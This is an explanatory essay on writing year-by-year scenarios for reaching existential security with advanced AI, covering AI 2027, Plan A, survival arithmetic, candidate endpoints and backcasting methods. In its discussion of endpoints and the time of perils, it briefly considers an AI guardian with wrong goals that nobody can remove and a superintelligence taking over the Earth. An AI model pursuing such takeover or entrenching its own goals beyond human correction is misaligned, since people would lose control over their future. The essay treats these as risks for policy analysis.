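# Scenarios of the path from today's institutions to a civilisation that can handle advanced AI

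## What these scenarios are and why people write them

A path scenario for advanced AI is an account, often dated year by year, of how the world could get from today's institutions to a state where AI no longer threatens humanity's future. Small research groups write most of these scenarios, for policymakers and for each other. The form is new, although planners were writing scenarios about nuclear war and oil prices decades earlier. The most detailed example so far, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, appeared in July 2026.

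People write these scenarios to fill a gap in the debate on AI policy. A politician might propose a next step, such as a ban on new data centres, a retraining programme for displaced workers, or looser safety rules to keep up with China. Few such proposals come with an account of what happens afterwards, until the danger is over. The blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing to Plan A, complained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that people cannot even picture AI going well, and that nobody can regulate or react sensibly without knowing what they are aiming for. He overstates it a little. Several researchers had already described endpoints, but mostly without saying which events, in which years, would lead there.

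### The basic terms

These scenarios usually end in what the philosopher Toby Ord calls existential security, a state in which existential risk is low and stays low, so that the total risk over the long future remains small. This is a strict condition, because even a small risk adds up if it recurs every century. In *The Precipice* (2020), which Michael Aird excerpts at length in *What is existential security*, Ord defines an existential risk as one that "threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". The definition covers extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a dystopia with no way out, so a permanent AI-backed dictatorship could count even if everybody survived it.

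Superintelligence means AI that far outperforms the best human experts in virtually every field. These writers worry most about reaching it through an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates rapidly because AI systems do the research that improves AI. In the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who heads the AI Futures Project, and his co-authors measure this acceleration with a "progress multiplier". The multiplier is 1.5 if AI assistance lets a company make in one week the progress that would otherwise take a week and a half. Diminishing returns still apply, but they arrive sooner. If human researchers would exhaust the available improvements in five to ten years, AI systems with a multiplier of 100 would exhaust them in about 18 to 37 days. Alexander thinks that even a nimble and competent government would have trouble responding if the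 whole change took a year or two.

Proposals for international limits on AI tend to start with compute, the specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI. Better algorithms also drive progress, but chips are physical objects that inspectors can count. Only a few companies design the most important chips and only a few factories make them, as Astral Codex Ten points out, and the largest data centres are too big to hide easily. The proposals also need verification, a way for each party to check that the others are keeping the agreement. A deal between rivals such as the United States and China has to leave each side better off even if it expects the other to cheat as much as it can.

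### Forecast, scenario, plan and path

A forecast is a statement of what will happen, or how probable it is, that somebody can later score. An invented example is "a 40 per cent chance of superintelligence by the end of 2035". A scenario is a concrete description of one way the future could unfold, not necessarily the most likely one. For example, the British Government Office for Science wrote the five scenarios in *AI Scenarios 2030* so that officials could test policies against them. It deliberately left out any new action by the UK government and expects the real future to mix elements of several scenarios, so nobody could sensibly mark the document right or wrong.

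A path is an ordered account of the events and decisions leading from the present to a stated endpoint. Unlike a plan, which describes what someone should do, a path has to include things no planner controls, such as how a rival government reacts. Alexander's complaint about most AI policy is roughly that it has a plan without a path.

Actual documents mix these types. *AI 2027* is written as a scenario but also aims to forecast ("Our goal is predictive accuracy"). A story has to happen in some particular year, and readers took that year for the forecast. In November 2025 its authors added a note to prevent misunderstandings about the date in the title. When they published, 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Their medians, the dates by which they thought its arrival as likely as not,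 were somewhat later. The two are consistent because a long tail of later dates can make the median later than the most likely year.

Plan A recommends a set of policies that it does not expect governments to adopt, then predicts what would happen if they did. According to Alexander, America makes only good choices because the scenario stipulates it, while everyone else, including China, acts according to their interests. Readers can therefore question whether anyone would adopt the policies and, separately, whether the policies would work. The objection "This will never happen" applies only to the first question, and its force is limited because the launch post for the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* claims only that the plan is plausible enough to aim for.

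The word also appears in "critical path", which has a strict and a loose sense. In project planning, the critical path is the longest chain of dependent tasks, which sets the earliest date the project can finish. Suppose that a treaty on AI needs monitoring equipment that takes engineers two years to build (Alexander estimates one to two years for real equipment), while diplomats need six months to agree on a text. The equipment is on the critical path, and the diplomats have eighteen months of slack, the time they can lose without delaying the treaty. Writers on AI strategy often use the phrase loosely, for any steps that nobody can skip. Both tasks in the example fit that loose sense, but only the equipment sets the date, and a government with limited money and attention would want to know that.

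### A short history

People were writing scenarios of this kind soon after the bombing of Hiroshima. Bertrand Russell wanted an international authority with control of all uranium and the sole power to make atomic bombs. To get there, he proposed that the United States use its temporary monopoly on the bomb to impose disarmament on everyone outside a close alliance with it, through one or two brief wars if necessary. Albert Einstein also wanted a world government, but by consent. He rejected preventive war because even a victory would leave Western Europe in ruins and the victors policing the Soviet Union for generations. Convergence Analysis, a group that works on AI strategy, revived these arguments in 2024 as a precedent for AI. They show that people can share an endpoint, such as one body controlling the weapons, and still disagree about whether to start a war to reach it.

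The word "scenario" entered strategy at about the same time. *The man who saw the future*, Art Kleiner's article in strategy+business, traces it to Herman Kahn, an analyst at the RAND Corporation. In the late 1940s Kahn began telling brief stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons, and Leo Rosten, one of the film people he spent time with, suggested calling them scenarios. By the mid-1960s Kahn's method produced dozens of possible forecasts at a time, many of them computer-generated. Kleiner thinks the method would have died out because it was so complex if Pierre Wack and Ted Newland, two planners at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, had not sought Kahn out.

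Shell's planning system at the time looked six years ahead and assumed more of the same. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, recalls that his first attempt to replace it failed. For the French market, he combined two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would liberalise its oil regime, into four stories that gave managers nothing to act on. He then separated what was uncertain from what had already happened but whose effects had not yet appeared. If heavy rain falls on the upper Ganges, he wrote, one can predict that the river will rise at Rishikesh within two days and at Benares some days later. For oil, this meant asking what each producing country would want. Iran's reserves would start to shrink in the later 1970s, so Iran would come to prefer higher prices to higher output. During 1972 and early 1973, Wack and Newland's team warned the company that oil could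 go from $2 a barrel to as much as $10, and by 1975 it had reached $13.

The planners did not foresee the timing, and they were not really trying to. A later history in the Harvard Business Review (2013) describes Shell's practice as having "never really been about predicting the future". The scenarios also did not reliably change what people did. Kleiner notes that Shell often ignored its planners' warnings. He also describes writing four scenarios for an internet company during the dot-com years, three cheerful and one grim. The managers paid little attention to the grim one, which turned out to be right.

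Shell's purpose also differed from that of the AI writers. It could not set the world oil price and wanted to be ready for whatever happened. A closer precedent for Plan A came from South Africa, where Wack advised the mining company Anglo American after leaving Shell. Clem Sunter, an executive there, published a bestseller in 1987 that described two futures: a "low road", on which white South Africans fought to keep apartheid, and a "high road", on which they accepted a multiracial society and pushed for growth. Sunter presented these as a choice and made clear that the high road was better. Kleiner repeats the common view that the book helped white South Africans see the value of a peaceful transition, though its effect would be hard to separate from everything else happening in the country.

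Two kinds of writing on existential risk then developed in parallel. One described destinations. Ord's book proposed a three-phase strategy in which humanity reaches existential security, reflects for a long period on what to do next, and only then sets about achieving its potential. In 2024 Convergence Analysis borrowed the military term "theory of victory" for an account of what success with AI would look like and how present actions could lead to it. The strategy in such a theory has to be plausible and actionable, so "getting lucky" with an unforeseen technical barrier does not count. The group discussed three candidates and declined to choose between them. *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues, compares nine. These are all high-level views without dates.

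The other kind of scenario moved forward by date, without an outcome chosen in advance. Kokotajlo (2021), in *What 2026 looks like*, described the coming years of AI one at a time, each following from the one before. He quotes a colleague, Buck Shlegeris, who had wanted someone to describe the world, including its GDP, in every year until the intelligence explosion, because Shlegeris did not know how to write even one consistent version except a ridiculously fast one. Kokotajlo meant to continue to the end, but stopped at 2026 and later said that he had "chickened out". In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander praised the result as almost entirely right, though he listed exceptions, and that reputation probably helped the sequel find readers.

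The sequel, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published on 3 April 2025, took the story to superintelligence. It has two endings, one in which the race between companies and countries continues and one in which it slows, and its authors stated that they were recommending neither. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look*. *Plan A*, fifteen months later, combines the two kinds of writing. It describes an outcome its authors want and gives a timeline, in which a deal between the United States and China holds off superintelligence until 2040.

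### Why the question became pressing in 2026

Early in 2026 coding agents, AI systems that write and change software with little supervision, spread very quickly, much as *AI 2027* had predicted. Writing software is a large part of AI research, so this was progress in the work that an intelligence explosion would depend on. In June the Government Office for Science replaced its 2023 scenarios to account for developments since. In July the AI Futures Project wrote that companies would probably build smarter-than-human AI within one to ten years. Many people reject that estimate. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, reports that the loudest objection to the plan, and in some ways the best, is that superintelligence is not coming soon and that nobody should make large sacrifices to slow something already slow. If the objectors are right, most of the urgency disappears.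 But waiting to find out is risky, because if smarter-than-human AI is one year away and the equipment to monitor a treaty takes one to two years to build, the equipment may well arrive too late.

### What the writers hope to gain

*Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, an essay from Convergence Analysis, argues that neither expertise in AI nor forecasting methods yield reliable predictions about advanced AI, so strategists should examine their options against several plausible futures. Kokotajlo wrote a scenario in 2021 because he expected to learn from the attempt. One thing he learned was "how little I know about the future", because at every step he had to ask what would really happen and often had no good answer. His group, the AI Futures Project, has since proposed the exercise as a test of other people's policy proposals. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* contends that many proposals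 fail when someone tries to write a plausible story in which the proposal makes the world better.

There are also political motives. Alexander says Kokotajlo wants Plan A to set a minimum standard, so that voters can ask anyone with a rival proposal where it leads and whether that is at least as good. He also cites the economist Milton Friedman's idea that real political change happens in a crisis, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready shapes what follows. This helps explain why the group would publish advice that, as Kokotajlo conceded to Axios, its audience will probably not take. But the argument depends on people recognising the crisis early enough to carry out a decade-long plan, which a fast intelligence explosion might not allow.

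Convergence Analysis gives another reason to write these scenarios, one that does not depend on a crisis. People who work on separate AI dangers can undermine one another without noticing, and two organisations may be working towards endpoints that cannot both exist. Stating those endpoints would expose the conflict. The group also thinks that aiming at one good outcome is easier than avoiding many bad ones, just as a chess beginner does better to learn one standard arrangement of the pieces than to memorise every opening trap. This comparison is weaker than the point about conflicting aims, because chess players agree on what counts as winning and people in AI policy do not.

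## The endpoint: what a world that can handle advanced AI must be like

The choice of endpoint affects the value of every earlier step on a path. Suppose a government can pay for either an international inspectorate for AI chips or a research programme on vaccines and secure software. The inspectorate is essential if the endpoint is a lasting ban on superintelligence, but the research matters more if the endpoint is a world where many countries hold powerful AI and can defend themselves against one another. A path with a vague endpoint can also stop too early. For example, it might end with a treaty that holds for ten years, although the danger may return in the eleventh.

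Ord's definition of existential security rules out that ending, because the risk has to stay low once it is low. *What is existential security* quotes his division of the work into preserving humanity's potential by getting out of immediate danger and protecting that potential with lasting safeguards. The ten-year treaty gets humanity out of immediate danger but provides no lasting safeguards.

### What an endpoint has to satisfy

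Convergence Analysis divides a theory of victory into an endpoint, which it calls the "endgame", and a strategy for getting there. The endgame should keep existential risk negligible for a very long time. It should also preserve "optionality", which excludes a safe but dystopian, or even mediocre, future that nobody can leave. The strategy should be plausible, which an immediate voluntary halt by every AI company would not be.

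The whole theory should also be robust, meaning that it works across all plausible combinations of strategic parameters, the uncertain features of the world that affect which strategy works, such as the speed of AI progress. The group doubts that any single pairing of endgame and strategy will be robust. It expects a good theory to look more like a set of conditionals, with one endgame to aim for if AI turns out to be easy to control and another if it is hard. It has also proposed a condition called sustainability, under which the yearly risk keeps falling instead of settling at a constant level.

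Convergence takes "a very long time" to mean an expected time to failure of several hundred or several thousand years. The low end of that range still allows substantial risk. An arrangement that lasts 500 years on average, with the same chance of failing every year, has an 18 per cent chance of failing within any given century. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, from all causes, at one in six, or about 17 per cent. An endgame could therefore meet this standard and leave humanity roughly as exposed as Ord thinks it is today. The standard makes more sense for a temporary refuge, and Convergence does accept an endgame that lasts only long enough for humanity to plan its future carefully.

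### The arithmetic of survival

If the risk of catastrophe is a constant 1 per cent a year, the chance of getting through a century without one is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent, so the chance of catastrophe is about 63 per cent. A smaller constant risk mostly postpones catastrophe. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an online essay, applies the same calculation to the 0.1 per cent annual risk of human extinction that the Stern Review, a British report on the economics of climate change, assumed. At that rate humanity has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving a century, but less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving ten thousand years.

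A falling risk can give a very different answer. The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, write the chance of never suffering a man-made catastrophe as

S = e^(−H)

where H is the total hazard, the yearly risk added up over all future time. Survival is possible only if H is finite. Suppose the risk starts at 1 per cent a year and halves smoothly every ten years. Then H = 0.01 × 10 / ln 2, about 0.144, and S = e^(−0.144), about 87 per cent, even though the risk never reaches zero. Half of the total hazard comes in the first ten years. If the decline started ten years late, with the risk stuck at 1 per cent until then, H would be 0.244 and the chance of surviving indefinitely would drop to 78 per cent.

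The risk also has to fall fast enough. Suppose it is half its original level after ten years, a third after twenty, a quarter after thirty, and so on. That would look like steady progress to the people living through it, but the cumulative risk would grow without limit, so humanity would have no chance of lasting for ever. Its chance of lasting even ten thousand years would be roughly one in two.

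A constant risk could still be good enough if it were tiny. *What is existential security* accepts either a yearly risk that trends downwards indefinitely or one that is extremely low and roughly stable. At a risk of one in ten million a year, humanity would have about a 90 per cent chance of surviving a million years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that puts the natural risk of extinction, from causes such as asteroids, below one in 870,000 a year, so an AI risk of one in ten million might add little to it. Catastrophe would still come eventually under any constant risk, but a risk this small seems good enough for most purposes. It is harder to know that the risk is so small, because nobody can measure a one-in-ten-million chance of something that has never happened. Anyone who claims the risk is that low has to explain what keeps it low, so it makes sense to compare endpoints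 by what keeps each of them stable.

### Candidate endpoints

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but Convergence does not count mutually assured destruction as existential security, because it works only while leaders on every side behave more or less rationally.

One possible endpoint is what Convergence calls an "AI leviathan", a well-controlled AI system, or an agency equipped with one, that stops anyone else from building dangerous AI. The first developer might impose it, or several developers might agree to set it up. Plan A ends close to this, with humans in 2040 handing AI systems powers they can no longer take back. The leviathan's huge advantage over everyone without comparable AI keeps the arrangement stable, and nobody has to trust a rival to keep a treaty. But if the leviathan has the wrong goals, the same advantage protects those goals. Samuel Hammond, whose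 essays on the subject Convergence discusses, prefers a "bounded" leviathan under human control, but anyone who seized the controls would then control the leviathan.

Whether this gamble is worth taking depends on how likely the guardian and the ban are to succeed, and on what follows if either fails. Convergence suggests rejecting the guardian if the first such system is more likely to have bad goals than a ban without a guardian is to succeed. This test compares the guardian's chance of failure with the ban's chance of success. With a 30 per cent chance of bad goals and a 20 per cent chance of a successful ban, it rejects the guardian, although the guardian would work 70 per cent of the time and the ban only 20. However, a failed ban may leave time to build a guardian afterwards, while a failed guardian probably leaves no chance to try anything else.

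A lasting ban on superintelligence avoids the gamble. Anthony Aguirre, whom Convergence quotes in favour of a ban, thinks people can get nearly all the benefits they want from less powerful systems, and can build superhuman ones later if they can show them to be safe. A ban holds for as long as governments control access to compute and trust one another to comply, but the first country to break it might gain a decisive advantage. Better algorithms also weaken a ban by reducing the compute needed to build a dangerous system. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants a worldwide ban with no exceptions, would lower the legal limit on computing power year by year to keep up with them. If the compute needed halved every year, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 100 in ten years, and in twenty years a single chip would be more than enough. The ban would then have to cover ordinary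 computers, and inspectors could no longer rely on counting a few large data centres.

A ban also does nothing about other dangers, some of which advanced AI might help with. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's basic model, a world that stops at any level of technology that carries some risk will eventually meet catastrophe. They imagine a shock that returns the world to its state in 1924. The yearly risk might be lower for a while, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if this happened enough times, one would presumably end badly. According to the abstract of a later version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), the growth rate that minimises risk is "typically positive". These arguments count more against halting technology in general than against banning superintelligence, since other research could continue under a ban.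 In the 2024 paper, they also accept that if the danger lies in running a particular experiment, never running it can lower the risk, and people who want a ban see superintelligence as that kind of experiment.

Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, coined the term "defensive acceleration" for a third approach. Many actors hold advanced AI and nobody guards them all, but defences such as secure software and protection against engineered diseases improve faster than attacks. Governments sustain this by funding defensive technology and discouraging or banning the offensive kind. Convergence judges the endpoint secure if the balance favours defence indefinitely, but that condition is hard to meet because one new weapon without a counter could end it. Companies left to seek profit have no particular reason to develop defences first, and thieves can copy a trained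 AI model far more easily than a bomb. It is also hard to tell in advance which technologies are defensive. David Thorstad's philosophy paper *High risk, low reward* gives the example of a system that can push an asteroid away from the Earth, which can also push one towards it. Ord thinks the second danger is large enough that research on deflection would be a bad idea. Convergence suspects that defensive acceleration works better alongside something like a ban than alone.

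Some proposals leave the final destination open. Ord and William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research group Forethought, have promoted a "long reflection", a stable period, safe from calamity, in which people work out what the most flourishing society would be. MacAskill generalises the idea in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026). He defines viatopia as "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future", of which the long reflection is one possible version. He compares humanity to people lost in the wilderness who do not know where they should end up but know they should climb to higher ground and look around. He does not want to aim at a utopia, because past utopias from Plato's *Republic* onwards look rather dystopian now. He also thinks that solving problems one at a time, most urgent first, will not be enough, because superintelligence will bring many huge problems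 at once and people will need some way to choose between, say, curing diseases sooner and slowing down to become wiser.

His provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes material abundance, the ability to avoid war, very low catastrophic risk, debate in which better arguments win over time, and structures that nobody can easily overturn. The list mostly describes success, so something still has to keep the risk low while people deliberate, most likely a guardian, a ban or strong defences. Viatopia therefore seems more useful as an extra requirement on those endpoints than as an alternative to them. Viatopia ends well if people agree on a destination and badly if one impatient company or country goes ahead alone. One reader who responded to Forethought doubted there would be enough public will to slow down. Another suggested never settling on a final answer, which would avoid an irreversible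 mistake but would require the stability to last for ever.

### The dispute over the time of perils

All these endpoints assume that existential risk can fall to a very low level and stay there. This idea is usually known by the astronomer Carl Sagan's phrase, the "time of perils". Sagan thought that some civilisations that gain the power to destroy themselves learn to limit it and pass safely through this period, while others perish. Thorstad doubts that anyone has given good reasons to expect the safe passage.

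He argues against the belief that reducing existential risk today has astronomical value. In his simplest model, every century has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r, so the expected value of the future is v(1 − r)/r. At a risk of 20 per cent a century, the future is worth only four times as much as a single century. Halving this century's risk adds half the value of a century, whether the risk falls from 20 per cent to 10 or from 2 to 1. When the risk is higher, halving it prevents more, but the future it protects is likely to be shorter, and the two effects cancel out.

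Reducing this century's risk becomes enormously valuable only if the danger ends soon and the later risk is very low. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent a century during the perilous period, and we can remove a tenth of this century's risk. If the period lasts two centuries and the risk then drops to 0.01 per cent a century, the reduction is worth about 160 centuries. (One sentence in Thorstad's draft gives this figure for a later risk of 0.1 per cent, but his formula gives 16.) The reduction is worth about three centuries if the period lasts twenty, and about 1.6 if it lasts two but the later risk is 1 per cent. Thorstad compares this to a person who has a 20 per cent chance of dying each day. Protection is worth a great deal if the danger lasts a weekend, but if it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and might as well enjoy the time left.

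People call the present existential risk high because technology has become so powerful. Future technology will be more powerful still, so Thorstad argues that the risk could well rise. He considers three reasons it might fall instead. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but they give little detail on how wisdom would reduce the risk so much. Even a united humanity might not be enough. If a country with 5 per cent of the world's people merged with all the others, it would be responsible for twenty times as many people, so existential risk could matter about twenty times more to it, but Thorstad thinks the risk must fall by a factor orders of magnitude larger. Settling other planets would help against asteroids, but Ord puts all natural risk over the next century at only one in ten thousand, and a colony on Mars would hardly stop a superintelligence that had taken over the Earth.

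The remaining argument for hope is that rich societies can afford more safety, so existential risk might rise and then fall, as some kinds of pollution do. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments. But he objects that Aschenbrenner's early version of it attributed the risk to consumption, when most of the feared dangers come from technology. He also objects to its assumption that societies would spend optimally on safety, because each country would prefer to leave the expense to others.

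Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their 2024 model answers the technical criticism. In it, the yearly risk is proportional to A^α × x^β, where A is the level of technology, x is the share of possible consumption that society allows itself, and β is greater than α. With α = 1 and β = 2, if technology and consumption both double, x stays the same and the risk doubles. If technology doubles but consumption stays flat, x halves and so does the risk (2 × ¼ = ½). As people grow richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so a sensible planner moves towards the safer choice.

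This shows that risk can fall even when every new technology is dangerous in itself, but not that governments will behave like the planner. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) gives a reason to think they will not. The more likely extinction is, the less reason people have to invest in a distant future they may never reach, and this short-sightedness keeps the risk high. The paper concludes that societies need institutions to make their collective decisions more far-sighted, including international coordination on AI safety. On this view, the risk will not fall by itself as the world gets richer, so anyone describing a path has to say who will reduce it.

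Thorstad also leaves AI out. In a footnote he mentions the argument that AI could end the time of perils, perhaps by placing civilisation under a single entity able to manage existential risks, but he sets it aside as too large for one paper. That is a big omission here, because the AI guardian is such an entity. *Extinction risk and longtermism* takes up this argument by distinguishing state risks, which last as long as some condition does, from transition risks, which people run once. If superintelligence is impossible, or if humanity survives its arrival, the danger may be over. But the invention of nuclear weapons was also a transition, and it created a danger that has lasted ever since. The essay concedes that some risk from AI might persist unless a benign system gains a permanent advantage over all competitors, so its argument depends partly on the guardian.

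Other replies rely on uncertainty. The same essay gives a 5 or 10 per cent chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. When a reader asked why not 0.5 or 50 per cent, the author answered that it was a subjective judgement. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* uses a much smaller probability, arguing that a 0.01 per cent chance of a future with 10^52 happy people still gives 10^48 people in expectation. These replies may well show that trying is still worthwhile, at least for readers willing to multiply tiny probabilities by huge numbers, but they give no reason to think that any particular endpoint would last.

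A path should therefore meet Thorstad's two conditions, even if one rejects his wider conclusion. Humanity has to leave the dangerous period fairly soon, and something has to keep the risk very low afterwards. "Soon" on his scale means within a century or two, so a delay of ten or fifteen years to make AI safer need not count against a path, as long as the risk during those years is not too high.

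### Locking in the wrong things

An institution that can stop everyone on Earth from building dangerous AI can probably also stop them from doing other things. Hammond describes a leviathan that restores order through "a Chinese-style panopticon and social credit system", with the collapse of states as the alternative. Permanent tyranny counts as an existential catastrophe, so a path meant to avoid such catastrophes fails if it ends in permanent tyranny, even if the AI is safe.

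Well-meaning people could also do damage by making their mistakes permanent. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a case in which growth in consumption slowly raises the risk of extinction. If developers fix an AI system's values before anybody realises this, the system may underestimate the risk and do nothing about it. The paper's conclusions are alarming even when the risk rises only with the logarithm of consumption, so that exponential growth in consumption raises it linearly. In this example, lock-in also harms safety, because the system cannot learn about a danger that its developers missed.

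Keeping everything reversible also puts the safeguards at risk. If each 25-year generation had a 2 per cent chance of repealing them, the chance that at least one would do so within a thousand years would be 1 − 0.98^40, or about 55 per cent. Forethought's list for viatopia includes both a wide range of possible futures and structures that nobody can easily overturn, but MacAskill does not say how to weigh one against the other.

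It may help to make as little as possible permanent. Many constitutions make elections and basic rights hard to change but leave taxes and wars to whoever wins office. A world could likewise make it hard to change the rule against building uncontrolled superintelligence and the procedure for replacing the people who enforce it, while leaving its larger aims open. Somebody would still have to decide which AI systems count as dangerous, and that power could grow, so it needs limits before the safeguards become hard to undo. Keeping options open also favours trying a ban, which people can lift, before a guardian, which they probably cannot remove. How long they can wait before turning to a guardian depends on how well the ban holds.

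## Filling in the years between: writing forwards and backwards

A writer who has chosen an endpoint, such as a ban that lasts until people know how to build superintelligence safely, still has to fill in the years before it. They can work forwards from the present, asking what happens next, or backwards from the endpoint, asking what must have come before it. Writing forwards mostly teaches the writer what people would probably do. That can be very different from what somebody would have to do to reach the endpoint, which is mostly what writing backwards teaches.

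### Writing forwards

To write forwards, the writer first describes the world today, including how good the best AI systems are, who owns the chips and what governments have already decided. The writer then extends measured trends, but only over the next period, perhaps six months. The harder step is working out what each company and government would do in that situation, given what it wants and knows. Their choices change the situation, and the new situation is the starting point for the next period. When the story stops being believable, the mistake is often several periods back, so the writer has to return to it and start again from there.

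Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* this way. They drafted the period up to mid-2025, then the next one, and so on to the end, then scrapped the draft and started again. For 2025 and 2026 they relied heavily on extending straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. For example, training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 arithmetic operations, nearly 70 times as many as GPT-3. In their story, the leading company is building data centres in late 2025 that can train a model with 10^28 operations, 500 times as many as GPT-4.

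The straight lines stop working in 2027, when the story's intelligence explosion begins to steepen them. From there the authors estimate how long human researchers alone would need to get from one milestone to the next, say from an AI that matches the best programmers to one that matches the best AI researchers, and divide that by how much they think AI would speed up the work. If humans would need three years and AI made the research seven times faster on average (both figures are invented), the step would take about five months. In the story it takes from March to August 2027. An error in either guess shifts the date, and the authors thought the progress they describe for 2027 could plausibly go up to five times faster or slower, so a year's worth of events might take anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

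People's choices can't be predicted from a trend. In the story's mid-2026, Chinese intelligence officers think they could steal the American company's best model, but perhaps only once, because the company would notice and improve its security. They can take the current model, or wait for a better one and risk getting neither. They wait, and steal the model's successor early in 2027. To better understand such choices, the authors ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the companies and governments.

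According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, an exercise lasts four hours and involves 8 to 14 people. It starts in April 2027 of the published scenario, just after an American company has built a superhuman programmer and China has stolen a copy. The project starts there because it considers its account of later periods nowhere near a robust prediction. Most sessions end with superintelligence, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few escalate to a world war, so the published scenario is one of several possible stories.

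Over 100 people gave feedback on *AI 2027*, and forecasters at another organisation, FutureSearch, made independent estimates of some of the dates. The AI Futures Project also offered $2,500 to anyone who wrote a high-quality alternative scenario. The offer was sensible because comments on a draft mostly improve the existing story, while someone writing a new scenario can start from the same facts and reach a different outcome.

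AI 2027 has two endings, which were written in different ways. Its authors wrote the first, in which the race continues, without a particular outcome in mind. They then wanted to show a more hopeful possibility, so they went back to a decision in autumn 2027 and asked what would most likely leave humans in control. They rewrote that branch several times. It was not written purely forwards, since they knew how it had to end before they worked out the events leading there.

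One person can write a scenario forwards in a few days. romeo (2025), a contributor to the forum LessWrong, wrote *A 2032 Takeoff Story* over three Sundays and published it partly to encourage others to do the same. The author concedes that the endings are weak, but writing the story required looking things up, which changed some of the author's opinions.

### Nearcasting

Writing forwards is hard largely because so much else could change before advanced AI arrives. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, avoids most of this difficulty by assuming that transformative AI (AI that could dramatically speed up science and technology) arrives in a world much like today's. He then asks how events would go and what people should do. He calls this "nearcasting", after nowcasting, in which analysts estimate who would win an election if people voted today.

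His own nearcast concerns an imaginary company called Magma, whose leaders have good reason to think they can build transformative AI within about a year. They train it by trial and error, much as companies train AI now, and cannot see much of what happens inside it. They can hold it back for 6 to 24 months without a competitor releasing something less safe. These details let us ask fairly precise questions, such as what Magma should do with the extra months.

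Karnofsky argues that if transformative AI comes soon, the world will still look much as it does now and people will have little time to think once events begin, so thinking in advance is especially valuable. Strategists can also repeat the exercise as the world changes and see whether their advice changes. He calls this a poor way to learn, but better ones are hard to find in this field. He also admits that his scenario is probably wrong to show a world that has barely changed a year before transformative AI, because the change afterwards would have to be extremely fast, and he expects a somewhat slower transition.

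A nearcast can describe the stage of a path in which transformative AI arrives. It is less helpful for earlier stages, because a writer who assumes today's institutions cannot also describe how better ones developed. This matters less if success does not depend on better institutions, as in Karnofsky's *Success without dignity*, a nearcasting story in which the world avoids catastrophe by luck.

### Writing backwards

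In the 1970s energy planners mostly assumed demand would keep rising as it had, and proposed large fossil-fuel and nuclear plants to meet it. Amory Lovins, an American energy analyst, thought future demand depended mainly on current policy. If he was right, planners who built for high demand were helping to create it. He suggested describing a desirable future first and then working back to the policies that would lead to it. As Quist recounts in *Backcasting for a sustainable future* (2007), Lovins called this "backwards-looking analysis", and in 1982 John Robinson proposed the name "energy backcasting" and turned the idea into a six-step method.

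The central step in Robinson's method is to model the whole economy in the final year and work out how much energy it would need. This exposes inconsistent wishes early. Somebody who wants cheap flights and no oil in 2050, for example, has to find another fuel for the planes before writing any of the history. The procedure is much the same for other subjects. The writer describes the endpoint precisely enough to check it, lists what must be true for it to hold, and asks what would have to come before each item, working backwards until they reach a decision that somebody could take now.

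In *Futures under glass*, Robinson (1990) proposed backcasting, or working back from a desired future to the present, for changes 20 to 100 years ahead. He wanted to compare how feasible different futures were and what each would involve socially, environmentally and politically, not to produce blueprints. One can also work back from an undesirable future to find out how to avoid it.

Quist also summarises when Karl Dreborg, writing in 1996, thought backcasting was most useful: the problem is complex and persistent, existing trends are part of it, markets will not solve it, solving it requires a major change, and there is enough time for radical alternatives to develop. Advanced AI seems to meet all of these conditions except perhaps the last. The upper end of the AI Futures Project's estimate, ten years, is only half the shortest period Robinson had in mind. A backcast for AI therefore has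 less room for steps that begin with decades of research or a slow change in public attitudes.

### Europe's water in 2050

*Combining participative backcasting and exploratory scenario development* (Kok, van Vliet and colleagues, 2011) describes a project that worked both forwards and backwards to plan for Europe's fresh water. People from government, business, science and campaign groups first wrote four forward scenarios to 2050. In "Economy First", for example, markets and new technology spread while inequality causes unrest, and in "Fortress Europe" crises and terrorism lead the continent to close its borders.

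The participants met again in Paris in January 2010 to work backwards from "sustainable management, supply and use of water". Each of four groups took one scenario as a fixed background. The groups listed the obstacles and opportunities in their scenarios, set milestones on the way to 2050, and then looked for actions that would reach each milestone, specifying who would act, how and when. Finally, participants and researchers searched the four timelines for elements that would help or matter in every scenario.

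The groups produced 243 items: 92 actions, 80 milestones, 44 obstacles and 27 opportunities. These yielded 15 "robust" elements, including public education, economic instruments such as water pricing, and partnerships between governments and companies. Some of the 15 were obstacles. All four groups mentioned a lack of money, and none seemed to find enough to reach the endpoint. All four also thought the timetable of the Water Framework Directive, the EU's main water law, was too optimistic, which was probably the most useful finding for water officials.

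The participants were precise about when things should happen but much vaguer about who would do them and how. Of the 13 who filled in a questionnaire, 85 per cent were satisfied with the forward scenarios and only 54 per cent with the strategies. Each group also weakened the goal to suit its scenario. The Fortress Europe group, for instance, wanted sustainable water only as far as was possible once people's security was assured.

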